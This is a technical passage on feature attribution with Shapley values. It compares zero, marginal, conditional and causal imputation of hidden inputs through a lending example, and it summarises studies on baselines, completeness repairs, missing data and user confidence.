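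They compared the two approaches in methods that train a selector together with a predictor, as L2X and INVASE do. Such comparisons usually have no correct answer to check against, so they used data in which the relevant inputs are known. Three of the datasets have eleven independent inputs, each drawn from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The sign of the eleventh input determines which of the others produce the label. Because the inputs are independent, drawing replacements for hidden inputs from the same normal distribution is exact conditional imputation.

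On the dataset where five inputs always matter, random draws led to better selections than zero fill once the selector could show about five inputs, and the predictions were also more accurate. This held even against zero fill with a predictor trained on random masks, as in REAL-X. On the other two datasets, where three or five inputs matter depending on the record, random draws did better mainly when the selector could show about five inputs or more. On one of these two datasets, the results from random draws also varied more between runs.

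Senetaire and colleagues also tried other constants, from −10 to 9, on the dataset with five relevant inputs. Both the selections and the accuracy got much worse when the constant was below −1 or above 1. Jethani and colleagues had recommended a constant outside the range of the data, which a predictor can't confuse with a real value, but following that advice on this dataset would have made the explanations worse.

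In a harder test, each image showed a handwritten digit beside a picture of clothing, in random order, and the label was the digit. Any pixel selected from the clothing was a mistake, because the clothing gives no information about the digit. When the selector showed about 10% of the pixels, filling in the rest with random draws from a simple statistical model of the images led to fewer of these mistakes than either form of zero fill, and fewer than LIME or SHAP.

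On photographs of faces, multiple imputation did only about as well as filling in a constant, whether the replacement values came from a generative model or from other photographs. The task was to recognise a smile, and the researchers counted a box around the mouth as the relevant region.

These experiments support random draws for methods that train a predictor and a selector together. The draws may help partly by making the mask harder to use as a code, as with Hide&Seek. The experiments don't measure how much averaging improves the explanation of a model that is already trained.

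### Compared with whom?

With a fixed baseline r, the Shapley values add up to f(x) − f(r). They explain why the applicant's output differs from the baseline's, so a different baseline can give different values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this with the product of two inputs, both equal to 1, and the same numbers apply to the approval rule. Against the baseline (0, 0), income and savings each get 0.5. Against (1, 0), savings get 1 and income gets 0, which is also correct because the comparison is now with someone who already has the income.

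An input that happens to equal its baseline value always gets a score of zero. Revealing it replaces a value with the same value, so F never moves, whatever else is visible. Zero fill therefore can't credit an input whose actual value is zero. Consider an applicant with low income and high savings, (0, 1), whom the model refuses because of the low income:

| Comparison | Score for low income | Score for high savings |
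|---|---|---|
| Zero fill, baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Whole rows from all applicants | −0.45 | 0.05 |
| An approved applicant, baseline (1, 1) | −1 | 0 |

Filling hidden inputs with zeros doesn't explain this refusal, because the model also refuses an applicant whose inputs are all zero. Filling them in from whole rows of data attributes almost all of the refusal to income, and comparing the applicant with someone the model approves attributes all of it to income.

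Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) give a medical example in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. A model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. For a patient whose blood sugar is zero, a baseline of zero gives this input no importance, although such a level would be fatal. The example uses Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. It then multiplies each input's total by x_i − r_i, the difference between the input's actual and baseline values, which is zero when they match. In images, a black baseline likewise gives black pixels no importance, even when they belong to the object that the network recognised.

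The meaning of zero can also depend on an arbitrary choice of coding. Chen and colleagues explain a linear model's prediction for a man from his height, weight and gender. If the data code men as 0, a zero baseline gives gender a score of 0. If the data code men as 1 and the model's coefficients change to keep its predictions the same, the score is −10. A mean baseline gives gender the same score under both codings, but it gives a score of zero to any feature at its average value. In this example, height and weight score zero because the man is of exactly average height and weight.

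For images, Sturmfels and colleagues considered a baseline that makes every pixel as different as possible from its actual value. No pixel can then match its baseline, but the baseline shows which pixels were dark and which were bright, so it fails to hide them. Random noise avoids this problem, although a few noise pixels will resemble the real ones by chance. Averaging over many noise images or training images reduces the effect of these chance matches but takes more computation.

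Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on 1,000 images by removing the highest-scoring pixels and recording how far the network's output for the correct class fell. Baselines of uniform noise and training images did better than most. A blurred baseline did just as well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. The test also has to fill in the pixels it removes, and the way it does so can favour one baseline over another. They did not name a best baseline.

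Merrick and Taly treat the comparison as something for the user to choose. They prove that when a routine draws complete stand-in records without regard to the visible inputs, its Shapley values are simply the average of the Shapley values against each record separately. In the lending example, the score for the approved applicant's income comes out as follows:

| Applicant compared with | Share of applicants | Score for income |
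|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 40% | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 40% | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 10% | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 10% | 1 |

The weighted average is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3, as before. Conditional imputation doesn't split up this way, because the pool of stand-ins changes with the set of visible inputs.

The result lets us replace the whole population with a more relevant group. If grading software gives an essay a B+, Merrick and Taly suggest comparing it with essays that received an A−, since the student presumably wants to know what kept it from the next grade. They applied this to a model of loan defaults that had rejected a borrower with a high income. When they compared the application with all others, the borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had a score of 0.00. When they compared it only with accepted applications, the scores were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened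 accounts mattered most in both cases (0.10 and 0.11), but the first comparison suggested that the other three features played no part in the rejection.

Averaging over a broad group can also conceal large effects that cancel out. When a model predicted 210 bicycle rentals for a certain hour, the hour of the day had an average score of only 3 rentals. But in more than 60% of the individual comparisons, it had the largest effect of any input, sometimes raising the prediction and sometimes lowering it.

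A small sample of stand-ins adds further uncertainty. With 100 records, the 95% confidence interval for the hour's average score ran from −36 to 15, so its sign was in doubt. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to 0.0 to 5.1. The SHAP software warned users who supplied more than 100 records, which discouraged the larger samples that this case needed.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) adds that the average prediction may not correspond to any real case. In the lending example, the average is 0.4, but every applicant gets either 0 or 1. It is odd to ask why someone was approved rather than 40% approved, but easy to understand a comparison with an applicant who was refused.

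### How people respond to the variants

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether these differences matter to people making decisions. They compared eight variants of the Shapley value. Six used one method each: zero fill, mean fill, uniform draws, independent columns, whole rows or conditional draws. The seventh drew stand-ins only from records whose model outputs fell in a certain range, much like Merrick and Taly's accepted applications. The eighth used versions of the case altered to produce a different output.

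Thirty-seven people, including five professional fraud analysts, carried out 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets covering maternal health, credit, income and card fraud. Participants saw the model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four inputs with the largest Shapley values. Every variant used the same layout, and participants didn't know which one they were seeing. They judged whether the case was risky and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

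No variant reliably made people's decisions more accurate, but several made people more confident. Compared with no explanation, the odds of reporting higher confidence were 1.58 times as high with conditional draws, 1.55 times as high with altered cases and 1.49 times as high with mean fill. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that such explanations could encourage people to rely on a model without helping them judge it.

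Independent columns had the highest clarity ratings, with odds of a "clear" rating 1.52 times the average. Zero fill had the lowest, at 0.57 times the average, and the median review with it took about 16% longer than with no explanation. Yet zero fill did best on a common automated test of faithfulness, which removes the highest-scoring inputs and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. Good results on such a test are therefore weak evidence that an explanation will help a reader.

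The variant closest to Merrick and Taly's proposal also scored poorly on clarity, at 0.68. This is only partial evidence against the proposal, because in their examples the user chooses the comparison and knows what it is, whereas the study presented every variant in the same fixed layout.

The confidence results also call for some caution, because the researchers trained neural networks to estimate the Shapley values quickly. The networks' top-ranked input matched that of a slower, more exact calculation 90% of the time with zero fill, 63% with conditional draws and 53% with altered cases. The networks were therefore least accurate for the two variants that raised confidence most, and the study can't separate the effect of the filling rule from the effect of these errors.

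## The full-information condition: agreement with the actual prediction

The filling routines disagree about what the lender's model would predict from income alone, but they all return 1 for the approved applicant when income and savings are both visible. That is the model's actual output. The full-information condition requires this agreement in every case:

F(x) = f(x) for every input x,

where F(x) is the partial-information prediction with nothing hidden. Covert and colleagues call a function that meets both this condition and the invariance condition a subset extension of f. Agreement on average isn't enough. A stand-in for the model that is 0.1 too high for half of the applicants and 0.1 too low for the other half has the right average but is wrong about everyone.

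### Where the sum rule comes from

Let the inputs become visible in the order 1, 2, …, d, and add up the changes in F:

[F(x₁) − F(∅)] + [F(x₁, x₂) − F(x₁)] + … + [F(x) − F(x₁, …, x_{d−1})] = F(x) − F(∅).

Every prediction between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Any other order gives the same total. An input's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the prediction over all orders, so the Shapley values also add up to F(x) − F(∅).

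This derivation doesn't use f at all. We can replace F(x) with f(x) only if the full-information condition holds, and then

Σ φ_i = f(x) − F(∅).

Game theorists call this sum rule efficiency, and Sarpong and Commey call it completeness. Lundberg and Lee (2016) adopted it as an assumption in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* because it forces the explanation to reproduce the original prediction. A year later they called it local accuracy.

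Suppose we use a surrogate, a second model trained to predict f's output from the visible inputs alone. For the approved applicant, f returns 1. If the surrogate returns 0.9 with every input visible, the attributions sum to 0.1 less than they should, because they explain the surrogate's prediction instead of the lender's.

The model has no actual output for an empty record, so no similar condition fixes F(∅). Yet F(∅) determines how much there is to explain, which is the sum of the scores. For a refused applicant with low income and low savings, that sum is 0 when hidden features are filled with zeros and −0.4 when they are filled from whole rows.

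Changing F(∅) alone shifts every Shapley value by the same amount, because each of the d inputs comes first in 1/d of the orders. With two inputs, raising F(∅) by 0.1 lowers each value by 0.05. This can't change which input has the higher value, but it can make a small positive value negative.

### Where shortfalls come from

Any routine that only fills in hidden features meets the full-information condition automatically, because when no features are hidden, f runs on x itself. This holds even if the routine fills in absurd values, so meeting the condition is no evidence that the values are sensible.

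A surrogate isn't guaranteed to match f even on complete records, because it learns to imitate f and may do so imperfectly. Covert and colleagues note that a family of models retrained separately for every set of inputs agrees with its own full-input model. That model may disagree with the lender's if the lender is using one from an earlier training run. Even if the two agree, the predictions from partial inputs come from other models, which may have learned different patterns.

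The output being explained may also differ from the one the lender uses. Suppose the lender recalibrates the model's probabilities to match how often applicants repay, and this turns a raw output of 0.9 into 0.8. An explanation of the raw output adds up to 0.9 − F(∅), but the prediction in the applicant's file is 0.8.

Many methods explain the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of the probability p. If F(∅) is a probability of 0.5 and f(x) is 0.9, the log-odds rise from 0 to about 2.2, and two equally important inputs get 1.1 each. These scores add up to the full change in log-odds. But log-odds of 1.1 correspond to a probability of 0.75, so someone who converts each score separately finds two increases of 0.25, which add up to 0.5 instead of the actual 0.4.

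Numerical approximation can cause a shortfall even when the explanation uses f itself. Integrated Gradients meets the sum rule exactly in theory, because adding up a function's slopes along a path gives its total change, but software approximates this integral with a finite number of steps. For the model that multiplies income by savings, moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in ten steps and using the slope at the start of each gives two attributions of 0.45, which sum to 0.9 instead of 1. With 100 steps, the shortfall is 0.01. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) avoids this error with networks designed so that a computer can calculate the integral exactly, apart from rounding.

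More steps would not reduce error that comes from the surrogate, so measuring the two kinds of error separately is useful. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) does this for methods that rebuild a model from human-readable concepts and explain the rebuilt version. Its "additivity error" measures how far the sum of the attributions is from the rebuilt model's output, and its "attribution error" measures how far that sum is from the original model's output. If the rebuilt model's output is a linear function of the concepts, the additivity error is zero for three common scoring rules, and the attribution error equals the difference between the two models' outputs.

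### Repairing the total

Suppose a model with two inputs predicts 1, and its surrogate returns 0.4 with neither input visible, 0.8 with either one visible and 0.9 with both. Each input's Shapley value is ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.25. The values add up to 0.5, but they should add up to 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 to match the model's actual prediction.

We can fix this by replacing the surrogate's output for the complete record with f(x), which takes one run of the original model. We can also set F(∅) to the model's average output. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) treat both values as trivial to evaluate and train their surrogates only on the other 2^d − 2 feature sets.

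Lundberg and Lee build the same constraint into Kernel SHAP, their version of LIME's linear formula with new weights. A set S gets the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)],

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The denominator is zero when S is empty or contains every input, so these two sets get infinite weight and the formula must match F(∅) and f(x) exactly. In practice, the software imposes the two equalities directly. Without them, a fit can miss the prediction even when F meets the full-information condition. For the approved applicant, whole rows give predictions of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. An equally weighted linear fit to these has an intercept of 0.3 and adds 0.3 for each visible input, so it gives 0.9 for the complete record.

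Another repair spreads the shortfall evenly over the inputs. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, use it to correct a network that estimates all the Shapley values for a case in a single run. If the network's estimates are φ̂₁, …, φ̂_d, the corrected values are

φ̂_i + (1/d) · [F(x) − F(∅) − Σ φ̂_j].

The correction moves the estimates to the nearest point at which they have the right sum. The true Shapley values also have that sum, so by Pythagoras' theorem the correction can't move the estimates further from them overall. Individual scores can still get worse. If the true values are 0.3 and 0.3 and the estimates are 0.2 and 0.3, the corrected estimates are 0.25 and 0.35. The total squared error halves from 0.01 to 0.005, but the second score, which was correct, is now off by 0.05.

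In their experiments, how much the correction helped depended on when they applied it. The table shows the average distance between the estimates and accurately calculated Shapley values:

| Correction | Census data (12 inputs) | Bankruptcy data (96 inputs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0501 | 0.0408 |
| After training only | 0.0406 | 0.0407 |
| During and after training | 0.0229 | 0.0295 |

Applying the correction only after training made almost no difference on the bankruptcy data, which is unsurprising because the sum is a single constraint on 96 scores. Adding a penalty for incorrect sums during training generally made the estimates less accurate. For images, Jethani and colleagues used neither the correction nor the penalty, and the explanations still did well in their tests.

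FastSHAP's correction uses F, which by default is a surrogate, so it doesn't remove a disagreement between the surrogate and f. In the lending example, it would bring the total to the surrogate's 0.5, not to 0.6.

### What the repairs hide

For exact Shapley values, replacing the final prediction and spreading the shortfall equally across the inputs give identical scores. With d inputs, each comes last in 1/d of the orders, so raising the final prediction by 0.1 adds 0.1/d to every score. In the lending example, both repairs raise each of the two scores from 0.25 to 0.3, which happens to be correct.

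Suppose the record also contains the last digit of the applicant's phone number, which both f and the surrogate ignore. Before the repair, the digit gets a score of 0. Afterwards it gets 0.033, and income and savings get 0.283 each. When the digit is revealed last, the prediction rises from 0.9 to 1 only because we switch from the surrogate to f. If we instead score each input by removing it from the complete record, the digit gets the whole 0.1.

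A total of 0.5 instead of 0.6 shows that the surrogate is inaccurate for this applicant. The repair also hides this evidence, because it makes the total correct by construction. The surrogate's predictions from partial inputs may be just as inaccurate, and neither repair corrects them. An analyst who repairs the total should therefore also report the original shortfall.

### How little the condition settles

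Zero fill gives the approved applicant's income and savings scores of 0.5 each, and marginal imputation gives them 0.3 each. Both routines meet the full-information condition. The two sets of scores have different totals, but both add up correctly because the routines start from different values of F(∅).

Agreeing on F(∅) doesn't settle the matter either. Let F(∅) be 0.4, and write a for the prediction from income alone and b for the prediction from savings alone. Then

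φ_income = ½(a − 0.4) + ½(1 − b) = 0.3 + (a − b)/2,

and savings get 0.3 − (a − b)/2. The total is 0.6 whatever a and b are. If a is 1 and b is 0.4, income gets all of it, and if the values are the other way round, savings do. With 20 inputs, the full-information condition fixes one prediction out of 1,048,576 for each case.

A more extreme example is the rule that sets F to f(x) when every input is visible and to 0 otherwise. It meets both the invariance condition and the full-information condition, and its Shapley values add up to f(x). But it gives every input the same score, f(x)/d, even inputs that the model ignores.

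### What a correct total can fail to reveal

Attributions that obey the sum rule may not answer a user's question, even with a sensible filling rule. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that some widely used methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near a given input.

The theorem applies to methods that are complete, meaning that they obey the sum rule, and linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of other models, its attributions are the sums of theirs. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with marginal imputation qualify, but the proof doesn't cover conditional imputation. The inputs must be continuous, and the class of possible models must be moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

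Suppose three models each have income as their only input. Incomes are spread evenly between £0 and £100,000, and an applicant earns £50,000. The first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as income increases, the second's falls steadily from 1 to 0, and the third's is always 0.5. All three return 0.5 for this applicant and 0.5 on average. With only one input, the sum rule requires that input's score to be f(x) − F(∅), the output for this applicant minus the average output, which is 0 for all three models. The applicant therefore can't tell from the score whether earning more would help.

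The same can happen with scores other than zero if the models are flexible enough. We can change a model's slope near the applicant and adjust its output elsewhere to keep the average, and therefore the score, the same. This isn't possible for an input with only two values. If a proportion p of people have the value 1, the score for someone with that value is (1 − p)[f(1) − f(0)], and its sign shows which way the output would move if the value changed to 0.

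The theorem concerns the worst case, so the scores for a particular trained network may still be informative, but the sum rule can't guarantee it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the model repeatedly to carry it out directly. For the applicant above, running the model at £49,000 and £51,000 would distinguish the three cases.

### When values are already missing

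So far every input has had an actual value. In practice, records often have missing values, which makes it less clear what "full information" means.

Suppose an applicant has a high income but the savings field is blank. The lender's software replaces the blank with "low", and the model outputs 0, a refusal. If the explanation treats savings as hidden and fills it in using whole rows of data, the prediction from all the available information is 0.5. The full-information condition fails because the explanation and the lender fill in the blank differently.

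Alternatively, we can treat the filled-in "low" as a visible value. The condition then holds, and with whole rows income gets 0.05 and savings get −0.45. But this attributes the refusal to low savings, though nobody knows the applicant's savings. It also conflicts with Lundberg and Lee's missingness property, which requires any input missing from the original record to get a score of zero.

A better approach is to treat the lender's software and model together as the predictor, with "not recorded" as a third possible value of savings. F then agrees with the actual output, and the explanation can attribute the refusal to the blank field. Some models, such as XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, already handle missing values directly in both training and prediction.

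Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data*, found that how gaps in the training data were filled changed the Shapley values. Training XGBoost directly on incomplete data could produce very different explanations from filling the gaps first. A method that led to more accurate predictions did not necessarily lead to more accurate Shapley values.

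In *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, Golchian and Wright (2025) deleted 40% of the values at random from data on 1,599 red wines and trained XGBoost to predict each wine's quality. Filling the gaps with averages raised the mean squared error from 0.41 to 0.48 and made the importance of alcohol, the most important input, far too low. Using 40 different random completions kept the error at 0.42. In simulations, filling each gap only once made confidence intervals for the importance scores too narrow, while multiple completions mostly brought their coverage close to the intended 95%. Checking the sum rule wouldn't reveal these problems, because each model's attributions can add up perfectly to that model's own output.

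### When the output is random

Some predictors, such as a language model that picks its words at random, can return different outputs for the same input, so F(x) can't equal f(x) on every run. Suppose the lender's model has a 90% chance of approving each applicant with high income and high savings, and refuses everyone else.

One option is to explain the model's output averaged over its randomness, so the condition becomes F(x) = E[f(x)]. With whole rows, F(∅) is 0.36, and income and savings get 0.27 each, which adds up to 0.9 − 0.36 = 0.54. This explains the applicant's chance of approval, but not why this particular run ended in approval.

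To explain the particular run, we can treat the random draw as a third input. Its value was favourable, and the output was 1. The total to explain is now 0.64, of which income and savings account for about 0.29 each and the draw for 0.06. This requires access to the draw, which users of a commercial model often don't have.

Without that access, we have to estimate the average from repeated runs. With 100 runs, the estimate's standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, so a shortfall of that size could be due to chance.

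## Should hidden inputs depend on the visible ones?

Suppose the lender replaces its approval rule with a score, 0.2 + 0.6 × income, which estimates the probability that an applicant will repay. Savings remain on the application form, but the formula doesn't use them. The applicant (1, 1) scores 0.8, and the average score over all applicants is 0.5.

When only this applicant's savings are visible, marginal imputation gives 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, because half of all applicants have a high income. Conditional imputation gives 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68, because 80% of applicants with high savings have a high income. The two routines give the same result for every other set of visible inputs.

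| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| F with nothing visible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F with savings visible | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| F with income visible | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| F with both visible | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value of income | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Shapley value of savings | 0 | 0.09 |

Both pairs of scores add up to 0.3, and both routines meet the invariance and full-information conditions, so those conditions don't determine whether savings should score 0 or 0.09. If income and savings were independent, the routines would give the same results on every row, so the choice between them matters only when inputs carry information about each other.

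### The argument from probability

Covert and colleagues observe that most models estimate either the probability of an outcome or its average value, given the inputs. They propose reading F(x_S) as the same kind of estimate, given only the visible inputs. Estimates for different sets of visible inputs must then jointly obey the laws of probability. If they do so for some distribution q of the inputs, F is called consistent with q.

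For a given model f and distribution q, the only consistent F is the average of f over the hidden inputs, with those inputs drawn from q conditional on the visible ones. Covert and colleagues prove this for models that output class probabilities (their Proposition 6) and for models that estimate the average of a numerical outcome (Proposition 7).

We can check the result by counting. Of 100 applicants, 50 have high savings, and 40 of those also have a high income. According to the lender's score, we should expect 40 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 34 of the 50 to repay, or 68%. A 50% chance of repayment for applicants with high savings is therefore inconsistent with the score and the counts.

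Copying whole rows can even produce values that don't fit any possible distribution of the inputs. Under the approval rule, copying whole rows gave 0.4 with nothing visible and 0.5 with either a high income or high savings visible. If these were probabilities of approval, 40% of applicants would have to be high on both inputs. Half of the people with a high income would have high savings, so another 40% of applicants would have a high income alone. Likewise, another 40% would have high savings alone. These three groups don't overlap, so together they would make up 120% of applicants, which is impossible.

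Consistency still allows many ways to fill in hidden inputs, because q doesn't have to be the actual distribution. Covert and colleagues point out that filling in fixed baseline values is consistent with a distribution in which everyone has those values. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, prove that for any case and any baseline, there is a distribution under which conditional imputation gives almost exactly the baseline scores. For the applicant (1, 1), a distribution in which each input is independently high for one applicant in a thousand nearly reproduces zero fill. Someone with a high income then almost certainly has low savings, so under the approval rule F from income alone is 0.001, compared with 0 under zero fill.

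So the laws of probability alone don't favour conditional imputation from the real data over zero fill. To prefer conditional imputation, we also need the premise that q should describe real applicants. Covert and colleagues call this the natural choice, and it is hard to dispute if F is supposed to be a belief about those applicants.

It is more doubtful that F should be a belief at all. The approval rule outputs decisions, which aren't estimates of anything. A weaker reading avoids this problem by treating F as an observer's guess at f's output. For any model f, the conditional average is the guess with the smallest expected squared error for someone who knows only the visible inputs and the distribution of the data. But the lender's software never infers income from savings, and an auditor who asks what it does with the savings field is asking about the software's own calculation, not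 what an observer could work out.

Covert and colleagues acknowledge that conditional imputation can make inputs appear important even if the model doesn't use them. They suggest other methods for readers who care about how the model calculates its output.

### The argument from intervention

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, start by asking instead how far each input is responsible for the output. They treat this as a question about causes, so they must distinguish between observing a value and setting it. For example, observing that an applicant has high savings tells us something about the applicant's income, but typing "high" into the savings field doesn't change the income field.

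In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(X_S = x_S) means that we set the inputs in S to x_S instead of observing them there. Janzing and colleagues separate the true features of a person from the values that the software receives. Normally each true feature determines the corresponding input, and the inputs together determine the output. Setting some inputs by hand cuts their link to the person and leaves the other inputs as they were, so

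E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_H)].

The right side is marginal imputation with whole rows. It breaks the dependence between visible and hidden inputs but keeps the dependence among the hidden ones. Calculating it doesn't require knowing whether income affects savings in real life, because the only causal claim is that the software's inputs determine its output.

Janzing and colleagues reverse the original account of SHAP, which treats marginal draws as only an approximation to conditional ones. They argue that the marginal average is the right quantity, and that researchers who replace it with better estimates of the conditional average make SHAP worse.

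Their main example is a model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ whose two binary inputs are always equal and are equally likely to be 0 or 1. When both are 1, conditional imputation gives each input a score of ¼, although the model ignores x₂. Marginal imputation gives ½ to x₁ and 0 to x₂. The Shapley value gives zero to an input that never changes F, but this rule doesn't guarantee zero for an input that f ignores. Under conditional imputation, x₂ can get a nonzero score because revealing it changes F.

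Sundararajan and Najmi therefore state the requirement for f itself. Their Dummy axiom requires an input to score zero if changing it never changes f's output, whatever the other inputs are. Conditional imputation violates this axiom. In Sundararajan and Najmi's test, a linear model trained on records of 442 diabetes patients ignored seven of its ten inputs, but conditional imputation from the training records still gave those seven nonzero scores.

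Another of their examples involves an input that the model does use. The model is 100x + y, and the combinations (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely. With conditional imputation, y scores 16.1 in the case (1, 0) and −7.9 in the case (1, 1). Raising y from 0 to 1 always raises the output by 1, but here y's score falls by 24. The score falls because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so learning that y is 0 reveals that the output is 100. A reader who takes the scores as a description of the formula would wrongly conclude that raising y lowers the output.

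They also argue that conditional imputation violates linearity, because the scores for two models don't add up to the scores for their sum. This objection is weaker, because the failure comes from changing the list of inputs between calculations. In their example, the first model uses only y and the second only x, and they score each model with its unused input left out. If we include both inputs throughout, the scores add up correctly.

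Sundararajan and Najmi recommend filling in hidden inputs from a single baseline record. They prove that this is the only method that satisfies the Dummy axiom, linearity and three further requirements, given some technical conditions. Under one of the three, raising an input can't lower its score if the model's output never falls as that input rises. This rules out the reversal above. The proof doesn't determine which baseline to use. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a rejected borrower might prefer one that matches the borrower on things nobody can change, such as age, so that these score zero.

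### Combinations that never occur

Setting inputs by hand can produce records unlike any real one. The lender's data contain all four combinations of income and savings, so the problem doesn't arise there. But if a form records both age and date of birth, marginal imputation will pair a 30-year-old's age with a pensioner's date of birth and run the model on the result.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that training does not constrain a model's output on such records. They also point out that two models can give the same outputs on all real data and still receive different explanations. In the example from Janzing and colleagues, where the two inputs are always equal, f = x₁ and f = x₂ give the same output for every record that can occur. Marginal imputation gives all the credit to x₁ in the first model and to x₂ in the second,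 while conditional imputation divides it equally between them in both.

The choice between marginal and conditional scores matters when someone wants to hide what a model depends on. If the other inputs determine a person's sex, a developer can replace the sex column with a formula that calculates it from them. The decisions stay the same, but sex has a marginal score of zero. Frye and colleagues came close to this with census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the sex column. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people. Averaged over the data set, the marginal score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional scores for the two networks remained similar.

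The experiment shows that a model may still discriminate when the marginal score is zero, but a positive conditional score doesn't prove that it does. In the lending example, savings score 0.09 only because people with high savings tend to have high incomes. If the form recorded sex instead of savings, with the same link to income, sex would also score 0.09, whether the lender had a legitimate reason to use income or had chosen it as a stand-in for sex.

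*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* calls the choice between the two routines a "catch-22". Marginal imputation depends on what the model does with unfamiliar records. Conditional imputation depends on which inputs we decide to count, which the paper shows by adding a column that duplicates another. Applied to the lender's score, its formulas give the following results when the form lists savings twice:

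| Conditional imputation | Income | Savings (total) |
|---|---|---|
| Savings listed once | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Savings listed twice | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The model ignores savings in both cases, but adding a second copy of savings reduces the credit given to income, because at least one copy is then more likely to become visible before income does. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore produce different numbers just because one data set contained a redundant column.

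Conditional Shapley values can give credit to a feature that the model never receives. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used a health survey of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then calculated conditional Shapley values with body mass index as a fifth input. Body mass index received credit even though the model didn't use it, and the scores of the four real inputs shrank. They see this as a possible way to detect bias through a characteristic that the developers left out, but add that checking the correlations directly would also work.

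### What the explanation is for

Chen, Janizek and colleagues conclude that neither marginal nor conditional imputation is right in general. Marginal imputation is "true to the model" and suits questions about a particular piece of software, while conditional imputation is "true to the data" and suits questions about the world when the model is only a tool for studying it. They tested each claim with an experiment.

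For the software question, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, an online lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, then replaced up to ten features with their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. Replacing features in the marginal order lowered the predicted log-odds of default much faster than replacing them in the conditional order.

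The test was almost certain to give this result, because in a linear model an input's marginal score equals the change in the output when we replace that input with its average, which is what the test measured. The test confirms that marginal scores describe changes to the record, but it doesn't show that an applicant who earned more would see the same change, because their savings and debts would probably change too.

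For questions about the world, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a Lasso regression, a linear model that uses few inputs and tends to keep only one from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley value found more of the 40 than ranking by marginal value, because conditional imputation gave some of the credit to genes that the model had left out but that were correlated with the ones it used.

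But when the researchers replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, which spreads its weight across correlated inputs, marginal scores did about as well as conditional ones. Fitting Elastic Net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. Someone looking for the causes of an outcome can therefore address the problem when choosing the model instead of when filling in hidden inputs.

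Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues give better evidence that conditional scores describe the data. If f were a perfect predictor, the conditional F would equal the true probability of the outcome given the visible inputs. They used survey data on ten drugs to predict whether people had taken LSD, and trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten inputs. The scores from these models matched the full model's conditional scores but not its marginal scores. So the conditional scores measured how useful each answer is for predicting LSD use, whether or not the full model relies on it.

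The two purposes don't always match the two routines. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, study the world rather than a model, but use marginal imputation. They apply it to the true average outcome for each combination of inputs. They have to assume that every combination the imputation creates could occur, because an impossible one has no average outcome. A trained model, by contrast, returns a number for any combination, even an impossible one.

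Which value to use for savings in the lender's score depends on the question. A programmer who wants to know whether deleting the savings field would change any decision needs the 0, while someone who wants to know what an applicant's savings reveal about the likely decision needs the 0.09. The applicant may want to know whether saving more would help, and neither value is a reliable guide to that.

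### Bringing in real-world causes

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues address the applicant's question in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020). Like Janzing and colleagues, they define F as the average output when we set the visible inputs. But they imagine changing the applicant's actual circumstances instead of the software's record, so other features can change as a result. If saving more leads to a higher income, for instance because people invest their savings in training, setting savings to "high" raises the expected income and therefore the score.

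The result depends on why income and savings are correlated. The table shows the scores for the applicant (1, 1) under four explanations of the correlation, all compatible with the same data. The last column uses asymmetric Shapley values, discussed below.

| Why income and savings go together | Causal: income, savings | Asymmetric: income, savings |
|---|---|---|
| Savings raise income | 0.21, 0.09 | 0.12, 0.18 |
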